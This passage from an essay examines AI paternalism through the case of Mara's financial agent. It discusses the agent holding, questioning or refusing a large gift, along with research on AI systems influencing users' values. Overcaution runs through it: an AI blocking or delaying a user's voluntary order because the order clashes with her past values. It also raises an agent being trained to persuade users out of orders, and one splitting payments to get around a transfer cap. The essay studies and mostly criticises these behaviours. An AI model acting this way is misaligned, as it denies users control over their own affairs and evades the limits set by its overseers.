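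Designers of checks therefore can't use people's later approval to prove that a check was soft paternalism. Suppose a company surveys people whose orders its agent blocked, and most of them are now glad. The survey may show that the blocks did them good, but whether the blocks were soft depends on how voluntary the orders were when people gave them. Arneson, who thinks hard paternalism is sometimes right, might approve of the blocks anyway, but he would still call them hard if the orders were voluntary.

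His examples concern later selves, but the argument seems to apply even more strongly to earlier ones. Next year's Mara has a stake in the decision because she will have to live on the remaining $80,000, while last year's Mara will never have to live with the result. If next year's Mara has no veto, it is hard to see why last year's Mara should have one because she held different opinions. Some philosophers defer to the earlier self, but as Ben-Moshe notes, that debate is mostly about patients who can no longer decide for themselves, such as people with dementia.

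Commitments are an exception, because on Feinberg's view people can voluntarily restrict their own later choices. But rejecting a movement is different from promising never to fund it, or from telling an agent to refuse any later request to fund it. Unless Mara made such a promise or gave such an instruction, her opinion from last year is only evidence about her.

A defender of the true self could reply that it exists now, and that the past is only evidence of what it is like. That is fair, but what Mara says today is evidence too, and she usually knows her present values better than an agent could infer them from her payment history. An agent that blocks a voluntary order because it doesn't match her past values is still a hard paternalist.

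### A model in which values can change

AI researchers face the same problem when they specify what a system should optimise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem formally, starting from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI that acts one step at a time. This model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

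In the standard model the reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in. Each one, θ, includes whatever affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
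- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′, and the person from θ to θ′, when the AI takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score a person in state of mind θ would give to that step.

The model represents influence through T, because an action can change θ as well as s. A person in one state of mind can also score steps that happen while she is in another. The model can therefore represent someone who, while thinking clearly, objects to a future in which an AI has manipulated her into being happy.

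In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. These are his scores for each step:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob in his natural state** | +10 | −100 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | +100 |

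Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him the material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the AI always to show it, even if he stops being one. No policy is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

### Judging Bob by real-time or initial values

The real-time standard scores each step by Bob's state of mind at the time. The AI chooses the policy that maximises the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t. This seems respectful because Bob judges each moment as he lives through it.

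Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 = 20, while showing the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, so the AI leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing the theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over ten steps, the totals are 100 and 800. With three or more steps, the AI converts Bob against his wishes and counts his later enthusiasm as success. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time follow roughly this standard.

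Even if the numbers are right, the sum supports a critic's claim that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if +100 from one Bob counts as much as −100 from the other, and philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can make such comparisons. Letting natural Bob raise his objection in proportion to the number of steps would not help, because the other Bob could raise his score in reply, and the escalation would never end.

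Under the initial standard, the AI scores every step by Bob's state of mind at the start, so it maximises the sum of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). If he starts in his natural state, the AI never shows him the theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, it keeps showing them. If he recovers, it will convert him again, ignoring his new objections. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Relearning his values from time to time may not help, because if the AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say again that he wants to remain one.

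The initial standard can even push people away from the values it is meant to promote. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that maximises his initial values urges him to become a poet, and keeps him writing poetry after he has come to hate it.

Mara's agent differs from these systems because its check only compares orders with a standard and has no score to maximise, but it can still cause a kind of lock-in. If it refuses whatever last year's Mara would have refused, she may change her mind freely, but the agent will still handle her money according to her old opinions. And if designers trained the agent to keep her values stable, it would have a reason to steer her away from books and people that might change them, which is the sort of interference the check was supposed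 to prevent.

### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose scores should count:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It converts Bob |
| Final | The person's at the end | It converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | It locks in Bob's first state and makes Derek a miserable poet |
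| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | It still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her values would have developed | It is often limited to doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It offers clickbait that she will regret |
| Privileged | Those of one state of mind that designers pick as correct | It depends on their picking well |
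| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind she could reach, none of which may find the policy worse than inaction | It often allows only inaction |

The researchers concluded that all eight objectives either invite undesirable influence or are too cautious. The examples are tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that they used their own judgment to decide which outcomes were bad. The result therefore shows that each objective fails somewhere, but not how often it would fail with real people. The privileged objective is fine if designers pick the right state of mind, but then the outcome depends mainly on their moral judgment and the formula adds little.

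Another example shows why a better formula may not help. Diana is on the couch, scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once a nudge has energised her, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions change her state of mind in the same way. Yet many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone would think it should nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the scores and the transitions has to treat the two cases alike.

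One could object that the model leaves out how each change comes about, which is important. Carroll and colleagues reply that collecting all this information and turning it into scores would be very hard in practice. In Mara's case, both the objection and the reply seem right. Her order might score −100 by last year's values and +100 by today's, whether the stimulator, the chatbot or her own reading changed her values.

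An agent that controls Mara's savings can't be neutral by doing nothing, even under ParetoUD, which looks like a natural choice for a cautious check because it protects every version of her. If inaction means leaving the money in the account, last year's Mara can veto any gift she would have disliked. Carroll and colleagues describe their baseline as a world without the AI system, where Mara might have sent the money herself, so by that baseline the hold needs justifying rather than the gift.

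### Attempts to go beyond the eight objectives

The most direct extension comes from Kanwal and Tran, who object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They slightly overstate the problem when they say that inaction always satisfies the rule, because the rule requires a better option whenever one is acceptable to every state of mind. In Bob's case, though, no such option is available.

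Further proposed limits on what an AI may do include reflective endorsement and bounded influence. Reflective endorsement requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with how things went when she looks back from her state of mind at the end. Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the AI moves her preferences away from where they would have gone under some baseline. It caps both the change at each step and the total over the whole period.

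Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, because he is delighted to be a conspiracy theorist, so bounded influence has to. One clear advantage of bounded influence over a rule against abrupt change is that it restricts what the AI does to a person and leaves her free to change her own mind. The chatbot that talked to Mara for months might never exceed the cap on each step, but its total influence could exceed the budget. Mara's reading would not count toward that budget. The difficulty is that someone has to estimate what she would have valued without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

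Someone also has to choose the baseline and the limits, and Kanwal and Tran accept that these choices are moral as well as technical. They add that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing course involves something like addiction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is unclear what aligning an AI with someone's preferences means once those preferences change. They think a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, on terms that everyone affected can agree to. A good human assistant would probably ask Mara whether she was sure, mention anything she seemed to have missed, and then send the money. This is sensible, but people would still have to choose between earlier and present values when they agreed on what a good assistant does.

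### When an experience changes the judge

Supporters of nudges, which steer people without closing off any options, often say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, points out that this standard works well for people who already know what they want and need help getting it, and he treats self-control problems as a separate category. But sometimes people would be content with the results of either of two nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it. Their approval then does little to justify the nudge, because they might have approved of a different one too.

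Mara could easily be in this position. If the agent sends the money, she may become more involved in the movement and be glad she gave. If it holds the money and keeps raising doubts, she may drift away and be glad the money wasn't sent. Either way, the agent will have helped shape the values that lead her to approve of its choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines an experience as transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also radically changes her core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test of whether people are better off by their own lights has no single answer for such experiences, because people may be happy whichever way they choose.

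They accept that a measure of welfare might break the tie, though they see serious problems in comparing such different lives on one scale. An agent that broke the tie this way would no longer be trying to determine what Mara values, so by Ben-Moshe's distinction it would be moving towards external paternalism.

Transformative experience also weakens the evidence about Mr. R.'s true self. When he said he would never prefer death, he had only imagined being paralysed. Living through the first few days changed his mind, but he does not know what it is like to live for years on a ventilator, and that experience might change it back. The doctors have a reason to make sure he knows this, but no reason to assume that the earlier Mr. R. understood his present situation better.

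A transformative experience can be understood only by having it, so Mara can find out what supporting the movement is like only by supporting it. The agent can warn her that she may come to want different things, and put her in touch with people who stayed in the movement and people who left. Both groups may be happy with how things turned out, and she will have to decide without knowing which one she would end up in. People decide whether to have children with the same kind of ignorance, and their choice can still be voluntary. Mara's choice can be voluntary too, even if it isn't fully informed. Her ignorance is therefore not a reason for the agent to hold her money until she knows more.

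## Whether questioning a principal can itself be paternalistic

Even when the agent has no good reason to hold Mara's money, it can ask her about the order. Most people wouldn't consider this paternalistic, because a question doesn't take away any of her options. Mill seems to have agreed. Cholbi (2016) notes that Mill ruled out compulsion and control as ways of getting people to act as they should, but allowed remonstrating, reasoning, persuading and entreating.

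The philosopher Seana Shiffrin draws a similar line. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) discusses her example of a man who wants help with a carpentry project and a friend who thinks he would benefit from learning to work alone. The friend isn't being paternalistic if she tells him so and persuades him to do the job himself, because she leaves the judgment to him. She is being paternalistic if she flatly refuses to help for the same reasons, because she then replaces his judgment with her own.

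If that is right, Mara's agent can't be paternalistic as long as it only talks. To test this, we can set aside the problem of delay and suppose that the agent will send the $120,000 as soon as Mara confirms the order, whatever reasons she gives.

### Tsai's argument that giving reasons can be paternalistic

The philosopher George Tsai argued in 2014 that a person can treat someone paternalistically just by giving her good reasons. In his main example, which Galley quotes, Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy, and a month left to decide. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and doubts that she will consider everything she should. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials about both professions. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to hearing that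 he is wrong. Every figure may be accurate, and Claire can still choose philosophy.

Tsai thinks rational persuasion is paternalistic when three conditions hold together:

1. The persuader is motivated by distrust of the other person's capacity to gather and weigh evidence for herself in a way that serves her well-being.
2. The persuader conveys this distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. The persuader intrudes on her deliberation, so that she can't engage with the reasons independently, as she would need to for the decision to be fully her own.

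The third condition connects Tsai's argument to the definition of paternalism as interference with liberty or autonomy. Peter doesn't change Claire's options, but he interferes with how she makes up her mind. If thinking a decision through for oneself is part of autonomy, he has interfered with her autonomy but not her liberty.

It is less clear how the first two conditions apply to software. Any distrust would have to belong to the people who wrote the rule, who have never heard of Mara. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, says that people object to paternalism because it shows distrust and intrudes on matters that are theirs to control. He thinks distrust matters more between individuals, while people mostly resent paternalistic laws for limiting what they can do, partly because a law addresses everyone. An official who announces that Americans should save more insults nobody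 in particular, but you might feel insulted if an in-law told you the same thing.

Mara's agent is a bit like both the official and the in-law. A company wrote the agent's rule for all its customers, but the agent puts the question to Mara alone and may mention things she said last year. If it asks everyone to confirm payments above $10,000, she can take the question as a policy. If she can tell that it is asking because her values seem to have changed, she may feel much as she would if the in-law had asked.

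Tsai also argues that friends and partners may interfere in ways that strangers may not, because they share a history, know each other well, and have trusted and been vulnerable to each other. An agent that has read years of Mara's messages may know her better than most of her friends do. But she doesn't know the agent in the same way, and she has never had the chance to tell it that it was making a mistake in its own life. Its knowledge of her is only part of what would entitle a friend to ask her awkward questions.

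### The replies from Davis and Bondy

In *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), Ryan Davis agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be objectionably paternalistic, but disagrees about why. He reads Tsai as saying that it is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, whereas Davis thinks it is wrong because it is contrary to her will.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions if Claire asked for the statistics. Peter might still have given her so much evidence that she did less of her own thinking, so Tsai could still find something to regret. On Davis's account she seems to have no complaint, since Peter did what she wanted. If she had instead asked him to stay out of it, he might wrong her by offering even one accurate, politely worded fact.

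Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, is less willing to give up the common view. He thinks that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge or understanding. He also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. That seems right, because Peter argues for a conclusion he has already settled on and won't listen to Claire's reasons. The example might then show only that people can be disrespectful when they persuade badly.

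Galley makes the related objection that each of Tsai's conditions is a matter of degree. People offer someone reasons only when they suspect she has missed something, so all persuasion involves a little distrust. Peter would have done better if he had thought Claire might have missed one particular article, mentioned it tentatively, and been willing to change his own mind.

Bondy and Galley are probably right that persuasion doesn't have to be like Peter's. But this is of limited help to a designer, because an agent has to question thousands of people automatically, and many of those conversations will fall short of the ideal. Tsai's conditions are still a good list of what to look for in those that do.

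### Two ways of asking Mara

Suppose the agent could phrase its question in two ways. The plain question is "This will send $120,000 to the movement, and you probably can't get it back. Shall I go ahead?" The pointed question is "Last year you called this movement dishonest. Are you sure these are your own views?"

The plain question is close to harmless by Tsai's conditions. It mentions one important fact that anyone might overlook, and if everyone who makes a large payment gets the same message, it conveys no distrust of Mara in particular. The pointed question clearly conveys distrust of her judgment. It less clearly intrudes on her deliberation, because she has already decided, whereas Peter intervened before Claire had thought the matter through. But Tsai accepts that persuasion can also come too late. By reopening Mara's decision, the agent suggests that she made it badly.

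On Davis's account, the wording matters less than what Mara wants. If she engaged the agent to carry out orders and told it to keep its doubts to itself, even the plain question may go against her will. If she worries about what chatbots are doing to her and wants to be challenged, she may welcome the pointed question. The agent has to know what kind of questioning she is willing to tolerate, which it can't learn by refining its wording.

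On Bondy's view, the natural complaint about the pointed question is that it is poor persuasion. By asking it, the agent insinuates that someone else planted Mara's views, but gives no evidence and leaves her no good way to show that they are her own. By contrast, if the agent tells her that the movement's accounts list no hospitals, she can check the accounts or reply that she never cared about hospitals.

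All three philosophers give the designer a reason to prefer the plain question, although Davis's reason depends on Mara. But the agent can learn very little from a question that conveys no distrust. If the new stimulator setting has made Mara manic, she will say yes immediately, and the agent will learn nothing from her answer.

The agent would do better to say what it has noticed and ask something Mara can answer. In the stimulator version, it could tell her that the setting changed on Monday and ask whether her sleep or mood has been different since. In the chatbot version, it could ask which facts about the movement mattered most to her, then check them. Both questions reveal some suspicion, but Mara can see the reason for it, and her answers could remove it. In the version where Mara simply read and reflected, the agent has no similar observation to report, so it should ask the plain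 question and not press further.

Some explanations of a person's behaviour are insulting even if nobody says them aloud. Galley discusses an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, whose wife praises the jasmine he is growing. If he attributes her praise to a good mood from finding a coin in a vending machine, he diminishes her. But if she criticises the jasmine after a bad day at work, he may be right to blame the bad day. Schroeder thinks the cases differ because we should identify a person with the most charitable interpretation of what she does.

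Interpretive charity can't tell the agent whether to attribute Mara's gift to her implant. Treating her generosity as a symptom is uncharitable if the movement is admirable, but it may be the kindest explanation if the movement is a swindle. The agent would therefore have to judge the movement before it could interpret Mara, and the check was supposed to avoid that judgment.

Keeping quiet isn't always more respectful than questioning someone. Galley imagines David, a professor who learns that Rebecca, a pregnant waitress, plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready but says nothing because he thinks she couldn't follow it. Galley argues that this dismissal is paternalistic, relying on Shiffrin's broad account of paternalism, which doesn't require concern for the other person's welfare. On the definition used here, David's silence isn't paternalistic, since he doesn't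 keep quiet for Rebecca's own good. But an agent that decided Mara couldn't be reasoned with and quietly blocked the payment for her sake would be paternalistic on either definition, and more insulting than one that asked her a blunt question.

A question is therefore sometimes paternalistic, though usually only slightly. If the agent keeps questioning Mara for her own good after she has answered satisfactorily, and this intrudes on her deliberation, it is a hard paternalist, however polite it is.

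### What developers tell their models to do

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should voice its concerns and then respect the user's wishes on matters within the user's own life. A $120,000 gift from Mara's own savings is such a matter, at least if nobody else depends on the money. Claude could tell her that the gift seems unwise, but its disapproval wouldn't be a reason to refuse.

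OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

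*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage in which OpenAI explicitly addresses paternalism. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgment with its own. OpenAI still wants the model to consider how a user might respond to information she lacks or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

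That last rule bears on the dispute about whose values should count. A designer might want the agent to refuse Mara's order because it predicts that, on reflection, she would side with last year's values. OpenAI's rule lets the agent treat that prediction as a reason to ask her, but not as a substitute for her answer. Mowshowitz also describes guidance on context, which says the model should use a person's history to adapt its behaviour, but not to override the details of her request. The agent could use last year's rejection to decide what to ask Mara, but not to override today's order.

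Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email has some of this problem, since most people know they write worse emails when they are furious and can usually agree on what it would mean to calm down. There is no such agreement about Mara. Her old friends might say she needs time to recover from her enthusiasm, while her new ones would say she is finally thinking clearly.

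*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revision to guide development from 2027. If Mara's bank caps transfers at $50,000, a model following the draft shouldn't split her gift into three payments to get around the cap. It is less clear what the draft implies about a model that resists its principal for her own sake. Such resistance would fit badly with putting human control first, but "human control" could mean control by Mara or by the company that deploys the agent.

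Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, then, a model may ask questions, warn and supply missing facts, but it shouldn't refuse a voluntary order because it thinks refusing would be better for the person. Mara may still get different treatment from different products because, as Newsroom America reports, OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within the limits it sets. A company that built a savings agent on one of these models might require a second confirmation for all large gifts, and the model would probably follow that rule.

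Models don't always follow their developers' written guidelines, so it makes sense to test them. HumanAgencyBench (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support human agency, separately measures whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user and whether it avoids manipulating the user's values. Both measures are needed here because an agent could sincerely tell Mara that the decision is hers and then talk her out of her choice.

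### How people judge advisers who leave the choice to them

Designers also have a commercial reason to care about how much an agent pushes. *Decisional Autonomy Undermines Advisees' Judgments of Experts in Medicine and in Life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 people. Participants judged advisers who left a decision wholly to the client less competent and less helpful than advisers who recommended an option. They were also less likely to return to the hands-off advisers or recommend them to others. Advisers did not anticipate these reactions.

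Kassirer and colleagues call this a preference for paternalism, but by paternalism they mean giving a recommendation. A doctor doesn't interfere with a patient's autonomy by answering when she asks which treatment to choose. The experiments do show that "it's entirely up to you" can sound like a failure to help. If an agent asks Mara whether she is sure but has nothing to say when she asks what it thinks, she may find it useless.

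The preference appeared only when people found the decision difficult. Mara came to the agent with an order, and in the version where she read and reflected, she may not find the decision hard at all. She might welcome the agent's opinion if she is torn, but otherwise the experiments give no reason to think she wants one.

### Why a strong persuader's question isn't neutral

The common view assumes that Mara can consider a question and then set it aside. That assumption is safer when the questioner is about as persuasive as she is. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A system that is good at persuading people to donate could presumably also be good at persuading them not to. Mara's agent would also have an advantage over a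 canvasser, because it has her old messages and can tell from them which objections once convinced her.

AI persuasion also seems to change opinions far more when it is open than when it is covert. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

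This result is somewhat reassuring about the chatbot version of Mara, because it suggests that slipping arguments into ordinary conversations doesn't work very well, although her chatbot favoured the movement openly and for months. The result is more worrying for the check. If the agent responds to her order by arguing with her, it will be having the kind of conversation that moved people by 21 points, to protect her from influences that may have been much weaker. An opinion about an economic policy is surely easier to shift than a commitment worth most of someone's savings, so the effect on Mara should be smaller. But the comparison between open and covert persuasion gives designers little reason to assume that the check is the weaker influence.

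Mara's agent is trying to find something out, whereas the AI systems in these experiments were trying to change people's minds, and a single plain question probably does little to change hers. But a question can include an argument. "You called this movement dishonest" reminds Mara of one side's case, and if the agent leaves out what she has learned since, it has chosen the evidence much as Peter did. The agent might also become persuasive without anyone intending it. If its developers counted every withdrawn order as a success and trained it on that measure, it would learn to ask whichever questions made people withdraw their orders.

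A check can therefore change the values it is meant to test. If Mara cancels the gift after a few questions, the agent may have discovered that the order never reflected her values, or it may have talked her out of something she wanted. The cancellation looks the same either way, so it doesn't prove that the check worked.

Developers could find out more by varying the wording at random. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 people withdraw their orders after the plain question, and 150 out of 1,000 withdraw after the pointed one. The pointed wording then accounts for about 100 extra withdrawals. If those withdrawn orders were involuntary, these people should have more faulty devices, false beliefs or signs of mania than the people who went ahead. If they don't, the pointed question is probably just changing minds. This test needs information that a company may not have and perhaps shouldn't collect without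 permission, but even without it, the difference between 50 and 150 would show that the wording strongly affected how many people withdrew.

### Asking with less influence

Several changes would make the agent's question less like an argument. The agent should let Mara explain her order before telling her what she thought last year. It should say why it is asking and that it will carry out the order if she confirms it. If it has to mention facts about the movement, it should include those both for and against the gift, and give her a way to check them.

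The agent should also leave room for an answer it didn't expect. Galley warns about persuaders who give an "authoritative air" by offering reasons while leaving the other person no room to argue back. An agent that treats each reply as an obstacle and responds with a new objection has this fault, even if it is courteous. If Mara says the agent has misunderstood the movement, it should be able to accept the correction and drop the point. It doesn't need to give its opinion unless she asks for it.

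It would also help if people wrote the questions in advance and the agent couldn't change them, because it then couldn't tailor them to whatever in her messages is most likely to change her mind. The wording should be the same whether she is making a gift to the movement or cancelling one. Designers could go further and have a separate system ask the questions, with access to the order and any specific warning sign but not to her whole history.

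An agent that asks only fixed questions learns less, because it can't follow up odd answers as a good interviewer would, and someone who is manic or has been deceived may get through a script without difficulty. The best compromise is probably to choose the questioner according to the evidence. A short script is enough when the agent has nothing to go on but a large payment and a change of mind. When there is specific evidence of a defect, such as a new stimulator setting and several nights without sleep, Mara needs a more searching conversation, preferably with a clinician who has no stake in the gift rather than with a very persuasive AI that controls her savings.

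## When delay or refusal leaves a person free and when it coerces

A question takes Mara a minute or two to answer. Holding or refusing her order can burden her much more, and it changes what she can do with her money as well as how she thinks about it. How free she remains depends on how much waiting burdens her and on whether she can send the money without the agent.

### Why a delay is an awkward kind of nudge

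A company might want to call a hold a nudge, since nudges sound harmless. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour "without forbidding any options" or significantly changing their economic incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria and enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, quotes a further condition, that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid".

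A warning on Mara's screen meets this definition, because she can read it and press send. So does a hold she can skip by pressing a button. An unavoidable one-day hold is harder to classify, because it forbids her option if that option is to give the movement $120,000 today, but not if it is simply to give the money. The hold also burdens her, because she has to wait and may miss an opportunity.

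Cornell reports that, according to Thaler and Sunstein, libertarian paternalism in its most cautious forms imposes "trivial costs" on people who reject the planner's preferred option. So a hold could be much like a nudge if it hardly burdens Mara.

Even a small burden may count as interference on Dworkin's definition of paternalism. Van Oosterum imagines Frida, who likes fried chicken and whose local government taxes fried food for the sake of her health. Frida can still buy the chicken, but on Dworkin's account the government has interfered with her liberty by discouraging her. A hold makes Mara wait, which burdens her much as the tax burdens Frida, so a short hold probably interferes with Mara's liberty a little and a long one interferes a lot.

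### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives a rough measure of the burden:

Cost = d·c + p(d)·V

- d is the length of the delay in days.
- c is what each day of waiting costs the person.
- p(d) is the chance that an opportunity lapses during a delay of d days.
- V is what that opportunity is worth to her.

Suppose another donor has offered to match part of Mara's gift. The match is worth $10,000 to her, but the donor may withdraw it at any time. Each day of waiting also costs her $5 in time and bother.

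| | Waiting | Expected loss of the match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One day, with a 1% chance of lapse** | $5 | $100 | $105 |
| **Ten days, with a 60% chance of lapse** | $50 | $6,000 | $6,050 |

The same rule could produce both results. If the agent holds an order until a human has reviewed it, the hold might last a day in a quiet week and ten days over a holiday. The one-day hold costs Mara $105, which is close to trivial for someone giving away $120,000, so it is nearly a nudge. The ten-day hold costs her $6,050, about 5 per cent of the gift. If the agent charged her that much to confirm her order, nobody would call the fee a nudge. It would be close to coercion because it would make the option very expensive.

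Nearly all of the ten-day cost comes from the chance of losing the match, so the length of a hold is a poor guide to its cost. If the match had a fixed deadline at the end of the fifth day, a four-day hold would cost Mara $20 and a six-day hold would cost her $10,030. An agent should therefore check for deadlines before deciding how long to wait.

The agent also has to decide what the match is worth to Mara. Last year she would have put no value on it, so an agent that used her old values would conclude that waiting costs only $5 a day. This would bias the agent towards delay in the very cases where she has changed her mind. The agent should use her present valuation, even if it doubts that valuation, because it is estimating what she will lose if the order turns out to be voluntary.

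The formula leaves out the insult of having to wait for permission to use one's own money. It also leaves out the benefit of a hold that catches a mistake, which designers have to weigh separately. Designers can't use the formula to determine whether a hold is soft or hard paternalism, because that depends on whether the order is voluntary.

### Sludge and useful friction

Friction is any delay, extra step or prompt that makes an action slower or harder without forbidding it. In *Levels of Friction*, Mowshowitz writes that people often do vastly less of something when they face a barrier, even one they could easily get past. If he is right, a hold may stop more gifts than its dollar cost would suggest.

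Thaler calls harmful friction "sludge". In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), he describes it as nudging for evil, which gets in the way of wise decisions. According to Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, he recognises it by "friction and bad intentions". Sunstein uses the word more broadly, for excessive or unjustified friction that makes it hard for people to get what they want. One of his examples is a university where students with mental health problems must first get a referral from a primary care doctor, a slow process that many of them find humiliating. Sunstein counts this as sludge even though presumably nobody at the university wants students to go without help.

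The people who wrote the rule for Mara's agent mean well, so her ten-day hold isn't sludge by Thaler's test, though it may be by Sunstein's. Sunstein's test is more useful to a designer because Mara loses the match whatever anyone intended. Intentions can also be mixed. If the company charges a yearly fee of 1 per cent on the savings it manages, her gift will cost it $1,200 a year in lost fees, so it has a reason to delay.

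Other writers want more friction. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue that designers have made digital life so smooth that people act without thinking, as when they click "I agree" on contracts they haven't read. They want regulation to add measures such as a delay before a social media post appears, or a question that tests whether a customer understands a contract's main terms. They compare these measures to speed bumps, which towns put on some residential streets but not on every road.

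Frischmann and Benesch consider friction acceptable when it serves a purpose, such as deliberation or safety, and its benefits outweigh the losses it causes. They accept that too much friction would probably bring the digital economy to a halt. But they think critics who call it inefficient should have to measure the losses and compare them with the benefits.

The two kinds of friction they suggest, a question and a wait, would reveal different things about Mara. If the agent asks whether she could get the money back after sending it, she can answer in seconds, and her answer shows whether she understands an important fact. A wait alone shows only whether she still wants to make the gift at the end. That is useful if the agent suspects a passing mood, but it reveals little about whether a chatbot has influenced her over months. It makes sense to ask the question first and add a wait only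 if waiting could reveal something.

Frischmann and Benesch write about American law, where courts are more likely to uphold rules that slow down speech if the rules are neutral about its content, as a ban on using megaphones at night is. A private company's agent doesn't face this legal test, but designers could borrow the idea. A one-day hold on every gift above $10,000 is neutral about where the money goes. A value-stability check can't be quite as neutral, because it treats a gift that fits Mara's past differently from one that doesn't.

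### Whether declining to help interferes with liberty

One could argue that an AI agent can refuse Mara's order without coercing her. If a friend won't drive her to the bank, she has failed to get a favour, but she is as free as she was before she asked. An agent that won't make her transfer seems to be like the friend. Developers may find this argument attractive because it would let them treat every refusal as a decision about their own product.

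Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, compares two cases. Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year if she doesn't start wearing earplugs. In the first case, her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she can't get to a concert. In the second, she needs to borrow Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Rob violates Fatima's property rights only in the first case. Groll thinks Feinberg would probably say that Rob doesn't interfere with Fatima at all in the second, because he doesn't limit her liberty.

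An AI could be in either position. A chatbot that declines to help Mara write a letter to the movement is like Rob keeping his own keys. An agent that controls her account and won't release the money is like Rob hiding her keys, because the savings belong to Mara. The argument from the unhelpful friend therefore doesn't apply to that agent. If the agent declines to make the transfer but immediately gives her control of the account, it withholds only its own services.

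Shiffrin's example of the friend who refuses to help with a carpentry project suggests that even someone who withholds only their own services can be acting paternalistically. On Shiffrin's full account, which both Groll and Cornell quote, one person treats another paternalistically if she does or omits something with these features:

1. She aims to affect the other person, or matters that are properly that person's to control.
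2. She substitutes her own judgment or agency for the other person's.
3. She does so about the other person's own interests, or about matters legitimately within that person's control.
4. She does so because she regards her own judgment or agency as in some way superior.

Shiffrin adds that someone can meet this description while acting within her rights. So Rob can be paternalistic with his own keys, and so can a company with its own software.

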